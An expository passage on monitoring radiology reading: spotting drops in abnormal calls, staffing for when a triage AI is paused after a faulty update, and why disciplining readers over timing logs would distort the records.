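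Readers can shorten a search today, but an addendum usually isn't written until someone looks at the scan again. The earlier signs also involve events that are much more common than errors. Suppose readers in the invented service report an abnormality in 20% of their 2,500 cases a week, including false alarms and harmless findings. That is about 500 abnormal calls a week, and chance typically shifts the total by about 20 either way. A 10% fall, to 450, would stand out within a week or two.

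Comparing each person's results at different times can reveal a problem even sooner. *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes a study that followed four cytology screeners for eight months. Two found significantly fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon, when they also worked faster. Their laboratory could reduce their afternoon workload and see whether the difference disappeared.

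A department should set its thresholds before it changes the budget, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. It should also check whether the AI or a scanner has changed. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a software update that disrupted a triage AI. An alert followed a week later, and the AI stayed out of use until staff had fixed the problem.

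If the AI is paused, people must read the cases it would have cleared. In the invented service, reading would then take 3,900 minutes a day, but the eight readers have only 3,120, so about 200 cases would go unread each day. A department that reduces its staff because of AI triage therefore needs an arrangement to borrow readers at short notice. Restoring double reading also requires extra readers, because existing staff would have even less time per case if they had to do the second readings within the same hours.

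Much of the recent work on monitoring concerns the AI rather than the people using it, and some departments don't yet monitor even the AI. In a 2025 interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage.

### Keeping timing logs out of disciplinary cases

A manager with detailed reading times may be tempted to press slow readers to speed up or to blame fast ones after a miss. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on their threat image scores. There seems to be no direct evidence on what happens when radiology departments discipline people over timing logs, but two kinds of harm are likely.

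First, the recorded reading times may stop being accurate. Readers may keep scans open to protect themselves, as they might after a lawsuit over viewing time. A reader who fears looking slow can sign off early and correct the report later. The department would then calculate its next budget from false data.

Staff may also report fewer errors, since an addendum may lead someone to look up how long the original reading took. Suppose readers make 100 errors a year and staff report half of them. A tighter budget raises the number of errors to 125, but fear of discipline cuts the share reported to 30%. The records will show about 38 errors instead of 50, and the manager may conclude that the tighter budget has made reading safer.

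To avoid this, a department can give managers reading times by type of case and shift, without names, and let readers see their own. It should treat results from seeded cases in the same way, especially as most readers will see too few for a fair individual score. Serious concerns, such as someone signing off scans without opening all the images, have to be an exception. A senior colleague should then re-read a sample of the person's cases, because a short reading time alone doesn't show that they missed anything.
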